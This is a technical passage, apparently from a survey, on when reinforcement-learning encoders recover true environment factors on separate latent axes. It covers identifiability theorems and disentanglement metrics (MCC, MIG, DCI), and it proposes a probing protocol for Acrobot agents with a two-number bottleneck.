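Let the true factors be $s = (s_1, \dots, s_K)$, let the observation be $x = o(s)$, and let $f$ be the encoder. The goal is that, for every axis $i$,

$$f_i(o(s)) = h_i\big(s_{\rho(i)}\big),$$

where $\rho$ reorders the factors and each $h_i$ is an invertible function of a single number. This is the axis-aligned grade written as an equation. An identifiability theorem states conditions under which every encoder that reaches the best possible training score, given unlimited data, satisfies it.

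Many theorems establish only the weaker result that $f(o(s)) = As$ for some invertible matrix $A$. The factors can then be decoded linearly, but a rotation may still mix them across the latent axes.

### Why independence is not enough

Independent component analysis (ICA) is the classical method for recovering hidden factors by assuming that they are statistically independent. It works when each observed number is a weighted sum of the factors and at most one factor has a normal distribution. Nonlinear ICA allows the observation to be any smooth, invertible function of the factors, and independence alone then no longer identifies them. As Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) explain in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, for any two observed variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ there is a function of both that is independent of $x_1$. So $x_1$ itself could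 be mistaken for an independent factor, even if it mixes several true factors.

For example, let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let one latent axis be their sum, and the other the percentile of $s_1$ among all cases with the same sum. When the sum is below 1, this percentile is $s_1/(s_1+s_2)$. The percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is, so the two axes are independent. Together they determine both factors, but neither axis matches one. Non-normal distributions make matching possible in the linear case, but they don't help here, because a nonlinear encoder can stretch any axis to have any distribution. The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues also relies on this freedom of nonlinear encoders.

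### Contexts and time

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner add an observed auxiliary variable $u$, such as the time, the previous observation or a label for the current conditions. The factors must be independent once $u$ is known:

$$\log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u).$$

The variable $u$ must also change the factors' distributions in sufficiently different ways. The theorem requires $2n+1$ suitable values of $u$, which would be nine for Acrobot's four factors.

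For example, suppose two factors both have variance 1 in one context, but have variances 4 and 1 in another. After a 45° rotation, the axes are uncorrelated in the first context but have a correlation of −0.6 in the second. Requiring independent axes in both contexts therefore rules out the rotation.

The method trains a network to distinguish real pairs $(x, u)$ from pairs in which $u$ has been shuffled. The network's score must have the form $\sum_i \psi_i(h_i(x), u)$, with one term for each latent axis. This restriction matters as much as the extra data, because a classifier that combined the axes freely could undo a rotation, just as a value head can.

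The previous observation can similarly serve as $u$. Suppose two factors of variance 1 evolve separately and have correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 with their own previous values. After a 45° rotation, each axis has a correlation of −0.4 with the previous value of the other. If both factors had a correlation of 0.9, this cross-correlation would be zero and could not be used to detect the rotation. The two equally slow waves on the 10×10 grid had the same problem.

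Normally distributed factors are generally a difficult case. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that a stationary Gaussian time series is too simple for their main theorem, so the recovered axes can still be linear mixtures of the factors. Under earlier results, such factors can be separated only if they differ from one another in their correlations over time.

### Sparse effects

An agent's actions are another observed variable, and many of them change only a few factors. In *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2024) use this sparsity as a condition for recovering the factors. The learner fits the latent factors together with a graph, which has an arrow from each action or past factor to every factor it influences, while keeping the number of arrows small.

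Their introductory example is a scene with a tree, a robot and a ball, in which the learner sees only images and actions. Suppose one action pushes only the robot. If the axes are the sum and difference of the robot's and ball's positions, the action moves both axes, so the graph needs an extra arrow. Choosing the sparser graph keeps the robot's position out of the ball's axis. But the learner could still mix some of the ball's position into the robot's axis without adding an arrow from this action, because the action already moves that axis. A second action that pushes only the ball would rule that out.

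The theory also covers partial recovery. For a given graph, Lachapelle and colleagues work out which factors may stay mixed and give a criterion for graphs that separate all of them. Actions that affect several factors can also be enough to separate the factors if their targets overlap in the right way. Sparse dependence over time can replace actions, as when each object's next position depends mainly on its own past.

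The theory requires that the factors can be recovered from a noise-free observation, that factors at the same time step do not directly influence one another, and that the influences vary enough. The last condition is needed because rotating two factors with identical linear dynamics and Gaussian noise leaves the number of arrows in the graph of influences unchanged.

### Interventions on single factors

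An experimenter who can hold one factor still has a more direct method. Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, first assume that the observation is a suitable polynomial function of the factors. An autoencoder with a polynomial decoder of the same degree then recovers the factors up to a linear mixture and a shift:

$$\hat z_k = a^\top z_{-i} + e\,z_i + b,$$

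where $z_i$ is one factor and $z_{-i}$ contains all the others. Next comes a set of observations in which $z_i$ never changes, and the learner requires one of its axes to stay constant over that set. Since the other factors still vary freely, $a$ must be zero, and the axis carries $z_i$ alone.

If the latent axes of an Acrobot encoder were $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $\theta_1 - \theta_2$, both would change when someone held the shoulder angle fixed and moved the elbow. A learner that requires one axis to stay constant during this intervention would therefore rule them out. The observations from the intervention must be labeled as such, but the labels don't need to include which factor was fixed or at what value. For smooth observation functions that are not polynomials, Ahuja and colleagues guarantee only approximate recovery, and the experimenter must fix each factor at many different values.

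*Causal Component Analysis* (2023) proves that when each intervention targets a single factor, identifying $d$ factors requires interventions on all $d$, so three would not be enough for Acrobot. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that with two factors, the learner doesn't need to know which factor each intervention targeted. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and Shanmugam, 2024) allows interventions that target several unknown factors at once, provided the interventions are diverse enough and the observation is a linear function of the factors.

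This approach is somewhat circular. *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) acknowledges that anyone who can intervene on every factor already partly knows what the factors are.

### Many tasks that each need few factors

*Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) gives the result closest to value learning. Many prediction tasks share one encoder, and each task has its own linear head. If the tasks vary enough, fitting all of them determines the features up to an invertible matrix. To remove the matrix, the method limits each head to at most as many latent axes as there are features its task depends on.

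For every feature $j$, each of the other features must also be used by at least one task that doesn't use $j$. The proof assumes infinitely many tasks, but it allows correlated features and lets the encoder discard anything that no task needs. In experiments on images of simple 3D shapes, the sparse method recovered strongly correlated factors, while a method that relied on independence did much worse.

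The 5×5 grid illustrates how this could apply to values. Suppose one value head is trained on a reward for reaching the left wall and another on a reward for reaching the bottom wall. The optimal values away from the goals are $0.9^{x-1}$ and $0.9^{y-1}$, so each head needs only one feature. If the latent axes were rotated by 45°, each head would need two axes, so a limit of one axis per head rules out that rotation.

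With the two corner goals used earlier, the same limit makes the distances to the goals the sparsest axes, so each axis still mixes $x$ and $y$ even though the method has worked perfectly. Sparse heads recover the quantities on which tasks differ, so recovering $x$ and $y$ requires tasks that depend on them separately. The theorem covers ordinary prediction with known labels, and applying it to value heads, whose targets move during training, is an extrapolation.

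### The 2026 theorems for agents

Several recent theorems concern world models, which are networks that predict how a latent state will change. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. The paper assumes that the true dynamics are linear with Gaussian noise and that the observation can be any invertible function of the state. It also requires the latent states to have a standard normal distribution.

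They need two conditions:

- *Predictability.* Take the share of each direction's variance that the current state and action predict. The smallest share must exceed the square of the largest. If the shares are 0.9 and 0.5, the condition fails, because the square of the first factor is 81% predictable and could compete with the second factor for an axis. The second harmonic displaced $y$ on the 20×8 grid in much the same way.
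- *Varied actions.* The actions must still vary in every direction once the state is known. Otherwise, the model can't separate the effect of an action from that of the state in which the agent takes it.

Even then, $f$ recovers the state $s$ only up to a rotation or reflection $Q$, so that $f(o(s)) = Qs$. Zhang and colleagues prove that every $Q$ reaches the same minimum, because the predictor can be adjusted to match. Adding actions and a model of the environment therefore does not by itself align the axes.

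In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) remove the remaining rotation. Rotating a standard normal distribution leaves it unchanged, so no test of the distribution can detect a rotation, and they use each factor's footprint, the set of observed variables it affects. If no two factors have the same footprint and effects don't cancel, the rotation with the fewest links between latent axes and observed variables recovers the individual factors, up to order and sign. In their experiments, this worked even when footprints differed in only one observed variable. When two factors had identical footprints, the method recovered the plane they span but could not separate them.

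Each of Acrobot's four factors affects a different subset of the six observed numbers, so the factors have distinct footprints. If the observations were photographs of the arm, the two joint angles would have the same footprint, because over all possible poses either angle can change any pixel within the arm's reach.

*IADD-TR* (intervention-aware dynamics decoupling with targeted regularization; Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses a zero action as a reference point. In each step of its model, the action first changes the state, and the environment then evolves by itself. The state between these two stages is hidden. A zero action must leave the observable part of the state unchanged in the first stage, so zero-action transitions show what the second stage does to known states. If the second stage is invertible, one can work backwards from the next state to find what a nonzero action did.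 The theorem requires zero-action data that cover all the relevant next states.

Prediction error can be a poor guide to how well a model recovers a hidden state. Liang and colleagues showed this in a small experiment with a simulated oscillator, where an action changed the velocity before the system evolved. Raising the share of zero-action transitions from 0 to 40% cut the error in the hidden state between those two steps from 4.043 to 0.0109. The error in predicting the next state stayed within about 8% of its original value throughout. They report only one random seed, but the drop in hidden-state error is very large.

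IADD-TR avoids the hardest part of the problem, however, because the model receives the state variables as numbers instead of having to find them in images. A second theorem covers additional latent variables, under variation conditions like those of nonlinear ICA. The matching between axes and factors can still change with the observable part of the state, so the theorem does not guarantee that each axis has one fixed meaning.

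*Meta-iLaD* (Ye, Piya and colleagues, 2026) gets its contexts from environments that obey the same laws with different constants, such as a pendulum's length or damping. The model infers these constants from a few example sequences and uses them to predict new sequences. For $m$ state variables, the theorem requires at least $2m+1$ sufficiently different environments, an invertible observation, and transitions that factorise, so that the next values of the variables are independent given the previous state and the examples. The last requirement is demanding because, if the examples leave a pole's length uncertain, that uncertainty affects the cart and the pole together.

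The theorem gives the full target for the state variables. On images of Pendulum and CartPole, the average correlation between true variables and their matched axes was at least 0.99. But Ye and colleagues model dynamics without an agent that chooses actions or earns rewards, so their result shows that a latent space can recover these variables but doesn't establish whether value training does.

*Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) gives conditions under which a world model recovers the task-relevant part of the state up to a linear map and a shift, and the whole latent state only up to an invertible map. A linear decoder can then recover the task-relevant factors, but individual axes need not match them.

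### Ordinary value learning against the list

The Acrobot agent of Todorov and Sabatelli has one task and two latent axes. It compares with the conditions as follows.

| Condition | Ordinary value training on Acrobot | Could the agent's actions supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| The latent state keeps every factor | Not required, and impossible in general with two axes | No |
| The objective treats the axes separately | No, the head can mix them freely | No |
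| Contexts vary | The data contain times and actions, but the loss does not use them to separate factors | Yes, if the agent explores |
| Actions have sparse effects | No, torque at the elbow accelerates both joints | Only if the environment offers such actions |
| Someone intervenes on single factors | No | Rarely, though a simulator that can set the state could |
| Many tasks each need few factors | No, there is one task with three action values | No, but extra reward functions could |

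The second row is decisive because the rotation argument holds for any dataset, so better exploration can't select the right axes by itself. The objective has to use the extra information, for example by penalising dense action effects or limiting how many axes each head may use.

Exploration still matters even with a suitable objective. A greedy agent's action is a function of its state, so the varied-actions condition of Zhang and colleagues fails completely on greedy episodes. Random actions restore some variation, but in Acrobot they only change the torque from the same motor, so none of them moves one joint without moving the other.

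The first row limits even a well-designed objective, because most of the theorems assume a latent state that contains all the factors, which value training doesn't guarantee. The multi-task theorem doesn't need this assumption, since it recovers only the features that its tasks use. Training many sparse value heads is therefore the most natural extension of ordinary value learning, though it would find an environment coordinate only if the rewards singled out that coordinate.

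### Environments that break the conditions

In Taxi, a grid task in which the agent picks up and delivers passengers, a passenger moves only when riding in the taxi. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues point out that the positions of the taxi and passenger are therefore not fully independent. If the taxi sometimes slipped at random, a passenger on board would move with it, so their next positions would be correlated even given the previous state and the action. Theorems that assume factorised transitions would not cover this case. The multi-task theorem might cover it, since it allows correlated features, but the tasks would still have to include situations where the positions differ.

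A method based on action effects cannot isolate a factor that no action changes. In DoorKey, the agent must find a key and open a door, so it needs to know where the door is, but the door's position stays fixed for the whole episode. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues' method, which relies on action effects, failed to identify the door's vertical coordinate.

*Observations that hide part of the state.* Most of the theorems assume that the observation determines the state. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (2026) shows that no method can guarantee recovery in every finite environment where two hidden states produce the same observations with the same probabilities. Recovery may still be possible in some of these environments.

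*Ada-Diffuser* (2026) gives conditions under which several consecutive observations can identify hidden factors. Even when a history contains this information, a model may not extract it. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, trained three well-known types of world model on Pendulum, CartPole and Reacher, then measured how well a nonlinear probe could read each physical variable. Relative to a control with shuffled targets, errors were mostly 0 to 7% for positions and 3 to 22% for velocities. Velocities were consistently harder to read when the models learned from images.

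### From a theorem to a trained agent

Identifiability theorems describe perfect solutions, but real training uses finite data. According to *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2026), the original auxiliary-variable theorems do not establish how many samples are enough. Some later work addresses this, including *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (2022).

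Optimisation can also fail. When Ye and colleagues removed a warm-up phase from Meta-iLaD's training on Pendulum, the average correlation for the state variables fell from 1.00 to 0.26. The prediction error rose about tenfold, which made the failure easy to notice. An agent's score is a less reliable warning, since Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found agents that earned high rewards even though their latent predictions went wrong within a few steps.

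Even perfect recovery gives the factors that the assumptions single out, which might not be the ones a person would name. Acrobot's observation includes the cosine and sine of $\theta_2$, so a search for sparse footprints would favour that angle. If the observation instead included the cosine and sine of $\theta_1 + \theta_2$, the same search would favour the sum, although the arm and its physics would be unchanged.

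## How to test the correspondence in a small environment

The factors a method recovers depend on its assumptions, so a fair test has to start with a list of factors that a person chose. The rest of the test is fairly easy in a small environment, because the simulator holds the true value of every factor on the list.

The researcher can also test states that the agent doesn't visit. Acrobot's observation is a simple function of two angles and two velocities, so the researcher can compute it for any combination of the four and pass it through the encoder. This removes the correlations that a skilled policy creates, such as the one between energy and progress towards the target.

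Small agents also take little compute to train, so the test can be repeated over many runs, which matters because a single run can be misleading. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained the same small image autoencoder from 25 random seeds. The reconstructed images were about equally good, but the match between axes and factors varied substantially. With two latent axes, a close match can also occur by chance, since a random rotation lands within 10° of a perfect match 22% of the time. Among 20 agents, chance alone would produce four or five such matches on average, and nine or more only about 2% of the time.

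### Scoring one axis at a time

The most direct score is a table with one row per factor and one column per latent axis. Each entry is the $R^2$ of a predictor that sees only that axis:

$$R^2_{ij} = 1 - \frac{\sum_n \big(s_i^{(n)} - g_{ij}(h_j^{(n)})\big)^2}{\sum_n \big(s_i^{(n)} - \bar s_i\big)^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the factor, $h_j$ is the axis, $g_{ij}$ is the fitted predictor, and the sums run over states that played no part in the fitting. If $g_{ij}$ is a straight line, an axis equal to $\theta_1^3$ loses marks for its curvature. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues use small networks instead, which give such an axis full credit.

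The order of the axes is arbitrary, so the next step is to pair each factor with its own axis in the way that gives the highest total. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues report the average over the matched pairs, which should be near 1, and the average of the largest other entry in each row, which should be near 0. They point out that even a perfect latent space can't reach the second target when factors are coupled. For example, if two factors have a correlation of 0.8, an axis that equals one of them predicts the other with an $R^2$ of 0.64.

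*Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) skips the one-to-one pairing and averages the best entry for each factor, so one axis can count for two factors. A score near 1 then shows that each factor can be computed from a single axis, but that axis may also encode other information. For example, suppose an axis equals an agent's position, which is always below 10, plus 10 whenever a door is open. A nonlinear function of this axis gives the position exactly, but the axis also encodes whether the door is open.

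Papers often call this kind of score the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), but they don't all define it the same way. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* averages $R^2$ values, while *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) averages the absolute correlations of matched pairs. A latent space rotated by 45° scores 0.5 under the first definition and 0.71 under the second.

MCC can also hide missing factors. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, built artificial latent spaces with known faults and checked which scores would detect them. When they kept a few factors perfectly and dropped all the others, MCC stayed at 1.0 because it counts only the matched pairs. An Acrobot bottleneck with two perfect axes would also score 1.0, even though it left out two of the four factors.

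### Mutual information gap and InfoMEC

Mutual information, $I(s_i; h_j)$, measures how much knowing an axis reduces uncertainty about a factor, whatever the shape of the relationship. Dividing by the factor's entropy $H(s_i)$, its total uncertainty, gives a number between 0 and 1 for a factor with discrete values:

$$N_{ij} = \frac{I(s_i; h_j)}{H(s_i)}.$$

The mutual information gap (MIG) is the difference between the largest and second-largest $N_{ij}$ for each factor, averaged over the factors. The gap for a factor is large when one axis carries much more information about it than any other axis does. If two axes hold identical copies of the shoulder angle, the gap for that factor is 0, even though either axis alone is enough to determine the angle.

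*Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) replaces the gap with ratios, because a gap ignores everything below the top two entries. Its three scores, together called InfoMEC, measure modularity, explicitness and compactness. For $K$ factors and $k$ axes,

$$\text{InfoM} = \frac{\frac1k\sum_j \frac{\max_i N_{ij}}{\sum_i N_{ij}} - \frac1K}{1-\frac1K}, \qquad \text{InfoC} = \frac{\frac1K\sum_i \frac{\max_j N_{ij}}{\sum_j N_{ij}} - \frac1k}{1-\frac1k}.$$

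InfoM is 1 when each axis carries only one factor, and InfoC is 1 when each factor appears on only one axis. If two axes both carry the shoulder angle, this lowers InfoC but not InfoM. InfoE, for explicitness, measures how well a simple model predicts each factor from all the axes together. With continuous factors and a linear model, it is the average $R^2$.

An axis that is mostly noise still contributes a perfect ratio to InfoM if its only other content is a faint trace of the elbow angle. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020) notes more generally that modularity and compactness can be high even when explicitness is minimal, so the first two mean little without the third.

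Scores for single axes can also understate how much information the axes contain jointly. On the 5×5 grid, $x+y$ and $x-y$ each remove 29% of the uncertainty about $x$, but together they remove all of it. MIG, InfoM and InfoC are all 0 for this pair of axes, while InfoE is 1.

These scores are awkward to use with Acrobot because its factors are continuous. The entropy of a continuous variable depends on its units and can be negative, so a researcher would first have to divide the angles and velocities into bins. The scores would then depend partly on how the bins were chosen.

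### DCI

DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts from predictors that see all the axes at once, usually collections of decision trees, and records how much each predictor relies on each axis. Let $W_{ij}$ be the importance of axis $j$ for predicting factor $i$. Dividing each column by its total gives proportions $p_{i|j}$, and the disentanglement of an axis is

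$$D_j = 1 + \frac{1}{\log K}\sum_i p_{i|j}\log p_{i|j}.$$

$D_j$ is 1 if the axis matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall $D$ is the average of the $D_j$, weighted by each axis's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's row, with $k$ in place of $K$, and informativeness is the average prediction accuracy. Disentanglement falls quickly as factors mix. With two factors, an axis whose importance splits 90% to 10% scores only 0.53.

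Disentanglement and completeness are averages weighted by importance, and a factor that the encoder has lost has almost no importance anywhere. Losing a factor therefore lowers informativeness but barely affects the other two scores. Joshi and colleagues prove that, with enough data, disentanglement and completeness both approach 1 for a latent space that holds a few independent factors perfectly and omits the rest.

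Redundant factors cause the opposite error. If one listed factor is the cube of another, a decision tree can predict either factor from either axis, and $D$ drops below 1 even for a perfect encoder. Adding the height of Acrobot's free end to the list of factors could cause this error, because the two joint angles already determine that height.

DCI also depends on settings such as the depth of the trees, as *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* points out, and its scores can differ sharply from MIG scores. One image model that Rasal and colleagues trained from 10 seeds averaged 0.83 on DCI disentanglement and 0.22 on MIG. This may be because several axes carried the same factor, which would reduce MIG but not $D$.

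### Rotated or missing

Unlike the per-axis table, a probe on the whole latent state predicts a factor from all the axes together, so it shows whether the information is there, regardless of how the axes divide it. Comparing the probe's results with the table is the most useful diagnostic in this kind of test.

The table gives the average $R^2$ of linear predictors over two factors, $x$ and $y$, which have equal variance. It covers four latent spaces, first when the factors are uncorrelated and then when their correlation is 0.8.

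| Latent axes | Matched axes, uncorrelated | All axes, uncorrelated | Matched axes, correlation 0.8 | All axes, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ and $y$ | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| $x+y$ and $x-y$ | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| $x+y$ on both axes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| $x$ and unrelated noise | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

If the factors are uncorrelated, the space rotated by 45° and the one that holds only $x+y$ look the same when each axis is tested separately, but decoding from all axes together gives 1.0 for the rotated space and 0.5 for the other. Changing the axes can recover $x$ and $y$ from the rotated space but not from the other, which has lost the information needed to separate them.

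The last row has the same average scores as the row above when the factors are uncorrelated, but in the last row one factor is perfectly readable and the other is absent. Averaging hides this difference, so the scores for each factor have to be kept separate.

Correlation makes the lossy space look better than the rotated one. When $x$ and $y$ usually rise and fall together, their sum predicts both well, and its per-axis score increases to 0.9. Joshi and colleagues analyse this case and advise using joint $R^2$ when factors are correlated. But even a joint $R^2$ of 0.9 is easy to mistake for a nearly complete representation. Sampling states evenly avoids most of the problem.

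Using both a linear and a nonlinear probe separates the remaining grades. Suppose the latent axes are $\cos\theta_1$ and $\sin\theta_1$, with the angle spread evenly around the circle. A linear probe for $\theta_1$ reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.61, while a small network can recover the angle everywhere except where it jumps from $\pi$ to $-\pi$. To avoid this jump, it is better to have probes predict the cosine and sine and to compute the angle from those.

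### What to compare a probe with

A probe's score is hard to interpret without a baseline. One baseline is the score of a probe trained on shuffled labels, where each latent state is paired with the angle from some other state. Shuffling removes the relationship between states and angles, so if this probe still does well on new states, something in the test is wrong.

Small samples can also make MCC misleadingly high. Joshi and colleagues found that it reached 0.83 for a latent space of pure noise when there were half as many axes as samples. Two axes and thousands of independent states are far from that ratio, but successive states in an Acrobot episode are nearly identical, so 10,000 visited states from 20 similar episodes may carry little more information than 20 independent samples.

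An untrained encoder with the same architecture and random weights is a stricter baseline, because it shows how much a probe can decode before the agent has learned anything. If the six numbers in Acrobot's observation are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a random linear projection onto two perpendicular axes preserves, on average, one third of the variance of each. An $R^2$ of 0.35 for the elbow velocity in a trained agent would therefore be no evidence that training had led the agent to represent that velocity.

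No two-axis latent space can raise the average $R^2$ above that of the random projection. For six uncorrelated variables, the $R^2$ values of the joint linear probes can add up to at most 2, one for each axis, and the random projection already reaches this total. Training can only change which variables get the larger shares. A score well below the untrained baseline suggests that training has discarded the variable or encoded it nonlinearly.

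### A controlled example from world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used many of these precautions in their study of latent world models. For each of three simple tasks, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, choosing random actions with occasional energetic bursts to cover a wide range of states. They froze each model and trained a separate probe network, with two hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, for every physical variable. They also ran linear probes for comparison.

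They split the data by whole episodes, using four for training to every one for testing. Splitting by individual states would have put nearly identical neighbours in both sets, and a probe could have succeeded by memorizing them. They trained a control on shuffled labels and expressed each model's error as a percentage of the control's. An error of 100% therefore means that a model predicts no better from the latent state than if it had been trained on mismatched labels.

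The errors of up to 7% for positions and 22% for velocities are small on this scale. If a probe's errors and the variable have distributions of roughly the same shape, 22% corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.95. In CartPole, the velocity errors grew at high speeds, where a small mistake matters most for predicting the next state.

The most convincing part of the test varies whether the input contains velocity information, since the probe should succeed only when it does. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider cut the input of two models from three CartPole images to one, which hides the velocities, the velocity error rose from about 10% to 130%. When they supplied the true velocities alongside the single image, the error fell below 2%.

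To create a case that only a nonlinear probe could decode, they also passed CartPole's true state through a fixed, invertible scrambling function. Linear probes did poorly on the scrambled state, while a nonlinear probe recovered the true state with an $R^2$ of 1. Someone who used only linear probes might have concluded that much of the state was missing.

The study doesn't include an untrained encoder as a baseline. The models' latent states contain between 192 and 1,536 numbers, and a random network with a latent state that large might preserve much of the input. The low errors show that the physical variables can be recovered from the latent states, but not how much of that is due to training.

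### Why the probe needs a limit

Making the probe more powerful until it finds the factor is risky, as work on a more ambitious kind of matching shows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined claims that a network implements a particular algorithm. To test such a claim, a researcher looks for an invertible map that rearranges the hidden state so that certain coordinates represent the algorithm's internal variables. The researcher then swaps those coordinates between two inputs and counts how often the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

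Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs always produce different hidden states, and that each layer can produce every output. The network must also have enough neurons in the right order for the algorithm's steps.

Their experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. In one test, language models had to work out who receives an object, as when Kristi gives Juana a mango. With a flexible map, the hypothesised algorithm matched networks with random weights 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only with the fully trained model. On a simpler task, judging whether pairs of vectors are equal, the most flexible maps produced a match of over 80% with a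 random network.

However, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names that the researchers had not used to fit the map. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard generalisation as crucial. They recommend using linear maps when there is reason to expect a linear encoding, and otherwise examining how accuracy rises with the map's complexity.

The same problem affects a probe on a two-number bottleneck. Among 20,000 sampled Acrobot states, probably very few share exactly the same latent point, even if the encoder is random, so a large enough lookup table could return all four variables for nearly every state. On a finite sample, then, almost no information is absent in the strict sense that no function could recover it. A researcher can show only that a probe of a stated size fails on new states.

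### Comparing distances

Similarity analysis doesn't require training a probe. The researcher takes many pairs of states, measures the distance between each pair in the latent space and in the candidate factors, and correlates the two sets of distances. Rotating the latent space doesn't change the distances, so it doesn't affect the result. With two independent, normally distributed factors of equal variance, the squared distances have a correlation of 1.0 if the latent space holds both factors in any orientation, and 0.71 if it holds only their sum.

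The method requires choosing how to weight differences in angle against differences in angular velocity, and this choice can change the result. It is most useful as a check on the probes, or for comparing two agents without naming any factors.

### A proposed test for Acrobot

The following protocol is a proposal, not a published experiment. It would test Todorov and Sabatelli's remark on Acrobot agents with a bottleneck of two.

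1. *Train the agents.* Train 20 agents from different seeds with the original settings, and keep those that match the score of an agent without a bottleneck. Save an untrained copy of each, along with several versions from after its score levels off, in case the axes keep turning.

2. *Sample states evenly.* Draw 20,000 states with both angles spread around the full circle. Gymnasium allows velocities up to $4\pi$ radians per second at the shoulder and $9\pi$ at the elbow, but the encoder's output at speeds it has never met would be arbitrary. A better range is the one that covers 99% of the states in the training data. Discard states in which the free end is already above the target line, about 18% of all poses. Collect a second set from greedy episodes, to reproduce the published kind of plot.

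3. *Compute the variables.* The environment factors are $\theta_1$, $\theta_2$ and their velocities $\omega_1$ and $\omega_2$. A separate list holds task variables that a person could name: the second link's angle from the vertical, the height of the free end, the number of steps the agent's own policy needs to finish, and the total energy. With Gymnasium's masses and lengths, the height is $-\cos\theta_1 - \cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)$ and the energy is

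$$\begin{aligned} E ={}& \tfrac12(3.5+\cos\theta_2)\,\omega_1^2 + (1.25+0.5\cos\theta_2)\,\omega_1\omega_2 + 0.625\,\omega_2^2 \\ &- 9.8\,\big(1.5\cos\theta_1 + 0.5\cos(\theta_1+\theta_2)\big). \end{aligned}$$

4. *Score each variable.* Fit linear and nonlinear predictors to each axis separately and then to both together. Between these steps, try every rotation of the latent plane in steps of 1°, choose the best angle on one part of the data, and score it on another. For the joint probes, also withhold a whole region, such as all shoulder angles within a 30° sector, and test there.

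5. *Run the controls.* Repeat the scoring with shuffled labels and with the untrained encoders. Then repeat it with the agent's estimated value $V$ as the only input, which shows what the latent state adds to a single number for expected success.

6. *Compare the seeds.* Pass the same states through every agent. For each pair of agents, check how well one latent space predicts the other after reordering and rescaling the axes, then after a rotation, and then after any linear map.

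In step 4, the per-axis table should include the cosine and sine of each of the two angles, because a single continuous axis can't represent an angle around the full circle. The axis would have to return to its starting value and would therefore take the same value at different angles. Strict axis alignment is possible only over part of the circle, so a separate check should leave out poses near the upright position.

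The results on evenly sampled states would have fairly different implications:

| Result | Implication |
|---|---|
| One axis predicts a factor and little else, in most seeds | The axis is aligned with that factor, and the remark is wrong about it |
| The same result in about a fifth of the seeds | The alignment is probably chance |
| Scores are low per axis but high after a rotation | The latent space holds the factors in an arbitrary orientation |
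| Only the joint linear probe does well | The factor is linearly decodable, but along a direction that no rotation puts on its own axis together with the other factor |
| Only the joint nonlinear probe does well, including in the withheld region | The encoding is curved |
| Every probe does poorly, and worse than on the untrained encoder | Training has probably discarded the factor |
| Scores are high on visited states and low on evenly sampled ones | The policy, more than the encoder, produces the match |

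Two features of Acrobot make some of these outcomes more likely than others. The first is its linear head. Unless the head's weights are degenerate, one can recover the two latent numbers from the three Q-values, so the latent plane is a linear view of the agent's action values. A perfect fit between the axes and the Q-values would then be guaranteed even before training, so it would not count as a discovery.

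Acrobot is also symmetric between left and right. If every angle and velocity changes sign, the optimal values of the two opposite torques swap, and their average stays the same. In an agent that has learned this symmetry, an axis for the average value would have no linear correlation with either velocity or with the sine of either angle, however much it depended on speed. Energy and height also stay the same, so they are better candidates for that axis. An axis for the difference between the two torques' values could still follow the direction of swing. The task variables may well score higher than any of the four environment factors, which would support the remark but still leave the axes partly interpretable.

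## Experiments: what ordinary reward training encodes

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 change one part of an agent's training, such as the learning objective or the reward, and measure which differences between situations its features still encode. The agents have wide latent layers instead of two-number bottlenecks, so the results concern which differences value training keeps or removes, not the shape of a two-dimensional latent plot.

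### Symmetries of a task

*Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) uses a 2×2 grid to explain when two situations pose the same problem. The goal is the top-right square. The agent reaches it from the bottom-right square by moving up, and from the top-left square by moving right. Reflecting the grid across the diagonal through the goal swaps these two squares, and also swaps up with right and down with left. Each reflected move earns the same reward as the original move and leads to the mirror image of its destination.

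An MDP homomorphism is a map from one task onto another, usually smaller, that preserves rewards and transitions. A symmetry provides such a map if it consists of a rearrangement $\sigma$ of the states and a rearrangement $\tau$ of the actions with

$$P\big(\sigma(s') \mid \sigma(s), \tau(a)\big) = P(s' \mid s, a), \qquad R\big(\sigma(s), \tau(a)\big) = R(s, a).$$

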